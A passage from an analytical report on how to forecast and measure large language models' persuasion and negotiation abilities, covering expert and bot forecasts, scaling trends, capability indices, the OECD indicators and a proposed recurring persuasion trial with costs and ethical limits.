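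Expert panels have made larger errors, even with a clear benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's median forecast for the best score on a set of difficult programming problems was 14 percent in 2026, rising to 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one quarter's problems. The problems change regularly and later sets may be harder, so this result doesn't quite fulfil the 2030 forecast, but it does suggest that the typical panellist expected much slower progress than was already happening.

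Another danger is confusing the share of a panel expected to choose a scenario with the probability of that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported a 23 percent figure as though it were the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match, and the institute restored that wording after a reader objected. The two can be very different. If panellists were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 60 percent a slower one, they would think the rapid scenario had no chance of being the most common choice. Questions about whether AI has become "highly persuasive" would be especially open to this confusion, because without a test, only the panel's opinion could settle them.

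### People against bots

A forecaster no longer has to be a person. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team made up of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots. A head-to-head score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
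|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) points out in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute, which is behind LEAP, reports a similar result from another comparison in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

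Most of these questions are unlike a forecast of persuasive ability. A typical one in the spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, which had a long series of past figures and an answer within months. Neither the people nor the bots have shown comparable skill at predicting LLM abilities several years ahead.

Bots could give a safety team fresh forecasts on dozens of persuasion and negotiation questions every week for very little money, and the team would notice sooner if those forecasts began to change. It should choose the bots carefully, though. Wilson found that the median or average forecast of the ten best bots was nearly as good as the professionals', while all 274 bots combined scored −12.08.

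### Extending the trend in persuasion

Forecasters can also measure persuasion in successive models and extrapolate the trend. The best data for this come from Hackenburg and colleagues, who estimated how much persuasion increases with each tenfold increase in training compute. Their estimate was 1.59 points across all models (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13) and 0.32 points among companies' own models (95 percent interval −1.18 to 1.85).

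Suppose a forecaster starts from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved people by 8.6 points. The projection is

effect = 8.62 + slope × number of tenfold increases.

The table shows the result for both slopes and the range implied by each interval. The last column adds the 3.5 points by which OpenAI's later version of GPT-4o exceeded this one.

| Training compute | Slope for all models | Slope for companies' own models | All models, plus the post-training gain |
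|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the older GPT-4o | 8.6 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| 10 times as much | 10.2 (9.7 to 10.8) | 8.9 (7.4 to 10.5) | 13.7 |
| 100 times as much | 11.8 (10.8 to 12.9) | 9.3 (6.3 to 12.3) | 15.3 |

OpenAI would have needed about 160 times the compute (10^(3.5 / 1.59)) to gain those 3.5 points from scale alone. A forecaster who relied on the first slope would not have expected that gain within seven months.

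The ranges in the table are also too narrow to use as forecasts for any particular model. They reflect uncertainty about the average slope, and individual models fall well above or below the line. For two larger models from the same experiments, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the all-model slope predicts effects of 9.8 and 10.3 points, starting from the older GPT-4o and using estimates of their compute. The measured effects were 10.5 and 9.1, so Grok 3 was less persuasive despite its higher estimated compute.

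A better projection would treat a change of method as a separate event with its own probability. Suppose a forecaster expects a tenfold increase in compute over some period and a 50% chance of another 3.5-point gain from post-training. The result is then either about 10.2 or about 13.7 points. The average is about 12, which matches neither outcome. A safety team should prepare for the higher one, which a single trend line with a narrow band would leave out.

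This still assumes that the gains add up, which may not hold as they get larger. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded, and a 100-point scale also limits the effect that can be measured. But the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt in their experiments already averaged 15.9 points. That is more than the table projects for a hundredfold increase in compute plus better post-training, so the effort testers put into elicitation can matter more than how new the model is.

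Later results can't reliably extend the trend line because the test changed along with the models. In the 2026 comparison with canvassers and debaters, LLMs moved people by 12.9 points, but the debaters had chosen the issues and the conversations were longer. Either difference could account for an extra point or two, so the result may overstate how fast models have improved since GPT-4o.

Forecasters don't yet have a trend in negotiation ability to extrapolate. *PieArena* compared many models on the same tasks, but its sessions with students involved only GPT-5, so it provides only one data point for comparing models with people. Its ratings of models against each other could start a trend if researchers kept some of the old models as opponents for new ones.

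### General measures of capability

Some measures cover many models over several years, which gives forecasters a much longer trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Its statistical model has roughly the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Because the calculation estimates capability and difficulty together, it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. It can also continue after the best models have nearly perfect scores on the older benchmarks.

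METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses time as its scale. It measures how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, a model would complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

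Neither scale is easy to apply to persuasion. METR's tasks come mostly from software, where it is fairly clear what counts as finishing a task. A conversation has no comparable length. A canvasser might win over one listener in ten minutes and fail to persuade another in ten years, but the second attempt is not a longer version of the same task.

The available benchmarks also concentrate on other subjects. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematics and coding account for 39.7 percent of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5 percent of US jobs. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem in a second, but testing persuasion requires hundreds of people, who must be paid and can't take the test fresh a second time. So an index built from whatever benchmarks exist will mostly reflect the skills that are cheap to test.

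Wan and colleagues partly address this problem with a method for generating work requests for all 2,087 of O\*NET's detailed work activities, including those that involve advising and selling. They estimate that writing their test questions cost less than $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, whose questions came from workers. The new benchmarks also predicted models' GDPval scores for particular occupations better than general benchmarks did. The requests are much closer to real work than a mathematics test is, but an LLM judge compares each answer with another model's, so a sales pitch can be rated better without persuading anyone to buy.

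General indices could still help if researchers first measured how index scores relate to persuasiveness. They could test 20 models with different scores on the same listeners, see how closely persuasiveness follows the index, and use the well-established trend in the index to estimate when models will reach a given level of persuasiveness. The experiments so far suggest that the fit would be loose, since models of similar size differed in persuasiveness and the ranking of models in *PieArena* changed with the type of deal. Even a loose fit would be useful, because forecasters could use it to decide how wide to make their ranges.

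### The OECD's scale for social interaction

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried to rate social ability directly. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, cover nine areas of human ability, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago and level 5 full human equivalence. The social interaction scale, as the OECD describes it, runs as follows:

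| Level | What a system at this level can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Detect that someone is present and give scripted responses |
| 2 | Recognise individuals, remember past events and detect emotions from tone and context |
| 3 | Interpret body language, infer intentions and take turns at an intersection |
| 4 | Attract a waiter's attention, notice that a student has lost interest or judge when to interrupt a group |
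| 5 | Fit into any social setting, understand deep emotions and anticipate social problems |

The panel of experts put GPT-4o at level 2. It had a strong memory for social information, but no body, no sense of identity and only limited social perception. AIBO, Sony's robot dog, is also at level 2, for nearly opposite reasons: it has a body and a basic identity but is much worse at solving social problems. GPT-4o had changed people's political opinions in experiments with thousands of participants, which nobody would expect of AIBO, so their shared rating can't be a good measure of persuasion ability.

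According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, a system earns a level only if it consistently and reliably has most aspects of that level. A text-only LLM will therefore almost inevitably stay near the bottom of a scale that includes gestures and body language, however persuasive it is. The rating may fairly summarize how far LLMs are from the full range of human social skills, but it does not measure each skill separately.

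Persuasion appears in a different scale, for problem solving, and only at level 5. A system at that level would "excel in conversational and persuasive tasks", but also form long-term relationships, settle conflicts, notice bullying and solve problems that span law, science and medicine. The OECD calls this level aspirational and beyond current technology. LLMs can meet the persuasion requirement years before they meet the others. Because the scale rates these abilities only as a group, the rating will not change when that happens, and it will give no warning that LLMs have gained the dangerous one.

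The published ratings describe systems as of November 2024. By then GPT-4 Turbo had reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and within two years LLMs had beaten champion debaters. In its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, the OECD lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of two priorities for 2026. New ratings would help, but readers still couldn't tell from a level 3 for social interaction whether systems had improved at persuasion, memory or gestures.

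The indicators are now the basis for another index of jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* calculates the gap between what AI can do in the nine areas and what each occupation requires. It finds AI furthest from work that needs interpersonal understanding, judgement and responsibility. Yet sales, office work, production and food preparation have some of the smallest gaps, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Frey and Osborne's ranking had the same odd combination, rating social skill as a barrier to automation but putting telemarketers at the top of its list of automatable jobs. A job's total gap across the nine areas can be small because the job makes modest demands overall, so a small gap doesn't show that AI has learned to sell.

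### A repeated trial with published forecasts

A better system would start with an independent institute repeating the same trial on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months. The trial could use four tasks that researchers have already tried, which are changing opinions on policy, raising money for charity, haggling over a price, and negotiating a contract that covers several issues. Each round would include text and voice. Negotiators would swap roles, and a failed negotiation would score zero, to avoid two of the weaknesses in earlier bargaining studies.

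Every round also needs human persuaders, chosen the same way each time. Public opinion on an issue can harden between rounds, and an LLM tested on the harder audience would look less persuasive than its predecessor. If professional canvassers talk with people from the same pool in the same month, their results will show the change. The organisers should also retest one old model in every round. Companies withdraw their models, so it should have downloadable weights that the institute can keep.

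The number of participants depends on how small a difference the trial has to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × SD² × (1 − r²) / δ²

people, where SD is the standard deviation of the final ratings and r is their correlation with the ratings people gave beforehand. If SD is 25 points, r is 0.8 and the aim is to detect 2 points, n is about 880. Without the earlier ratings it would be about 2,450. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 3,500 people in each group even with them, so a trial that hopes to notice small yearly improvements will be expensive.

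Suppose, with invented prices, that each participant costs £4 and a canvasser costs £40 an hour. Three groups of 900 people, one for the LLM, one for the canvassers and one as a control, would cost £10,800. The canvassers' 900 conversations, at 15 minutes each, would add £9,000. The total would be about £20,000 for one task in one format. Testing four tasks in both text and voice twice a year would cost about £320,000 a year. Each additional model would add £3,600 per task and format each time. Salaries and the work of preparing the models would cost extra. This is a lot for a university department but very little for a company that trains frontier models.

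#### Elicitation and cost

Testers should report two results for each model, one with a simple instruction to persuade and one after a serious attempt to make it as persuasive as possible. The second should include the best known prompts, software that looks up facts, and a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues regard their reward-model results as a probable lower bound, because the system chose only among replies written under a single prompt. Publishing the hours and computing power spent on the second test would help readers judge how much of a higher score is due to the testers' effort rather than the model's ability.

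The trial should also report what it costs to persuade one more person:

cost = (cost of finding a listener + cost of the conversation) / extra share of people persuaded.

Suppose it costs £2 to find a listener. An LLM conversation then costs 5 pence and persuades 20 more people in every hundred than a control conversation would, while a conversation with a canvasser costs £8 and persuades 10 more. The cost per person persuaded is £2.05 / 0.20, or about £10, for the LLM and £10 / 0.10, or £100, for the canvasser. If a willing listener costs £50 to find, these costs rise to about £250 and £580, and the LLM's advantage falls from about tenfold to little more than twofold. Paid experiments don't include this cost in their results because the researchers have already paid for the listener's time, so a forecast that leaves it out could greatly overestimate the danger.

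#### Questions with dates

The institute would then publish questions that its own trial can settle, for example:

| Deadline | Question |
|---|---|
| End of 2027 | In voice calls, will an LLM raise at least twice as much for charity per person as professional fundraisers? |
| End of 2027 | Will at least half of an LLM's effect on policy opinions remain after six months? |
| Mid-2028 | Will an LLM average at least 60 percent of the available gain against professional buyers in contracts with several issues? |
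| Mid-2028 | Will an LLM's cost per extra donor, including the cost of finding listeners, be less than a tenth of a fundraiser's? |

Forecasters can start from existing results. In text, Claude raised about three times as much as the canvassers. GPT-5 got 46 percent of the gain against students in the job negotiation. The effects on opinions had mostly disappeared within five to ten months. No AI company can cancel these questions by rewriting its safety framework, which is the problem that ended the 2025 forecast about persuasion. The institute should name a second organisation to run the trial if it loses its funding.

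Professional forecasters, persuasion researchers and AI bots should all answer, and the institute should publish each group's forecasts before the trial. It should also record what a simple extension of the trend predicts. The comparison is then

skill = 1 − (forecasters' Brier score / trend's Brier score).

A result above zero means the forecasters were more accurate than the trend, and a result below zero means they were less accurate. Finding out which group forecasts better will take several years and dozens of questions, so it is better to ask about many small steps than about one distant threshold.

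A new post-training method can make models more persuasive within months, so a major release should trigger an extra round outside the regular schedule, with updated forecasts and ratings. Testing models before release would be better still, but companies would have to give the institute access.

#### Ethical limits

Strong elicitation makes the trial more informative but worse for participants. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, each participant received between six and seven false claims, out of about 22. The researchers had informed consent and approval from review boards at Oxford, MIT and AISI. A trial that recruits thousands of people twice a year should also correct the false claims afterwards and check whether the corrections worked.

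Publishing everything could help fraudsters and propagandists. To check the institute's conclusions, outsiders need the test questions, raw results and analysis, but not a reward model trained to pick the most persuasive reply. The institute could let approved researchers inspect such tools on its own computers, though this would be less open than publishing them.

The trial could put only small bonuses or invented accounts at stake, so the organisers would have to set its alert thresholds well below the level of ability that could cause severe harm, and they would have to guess how far below.
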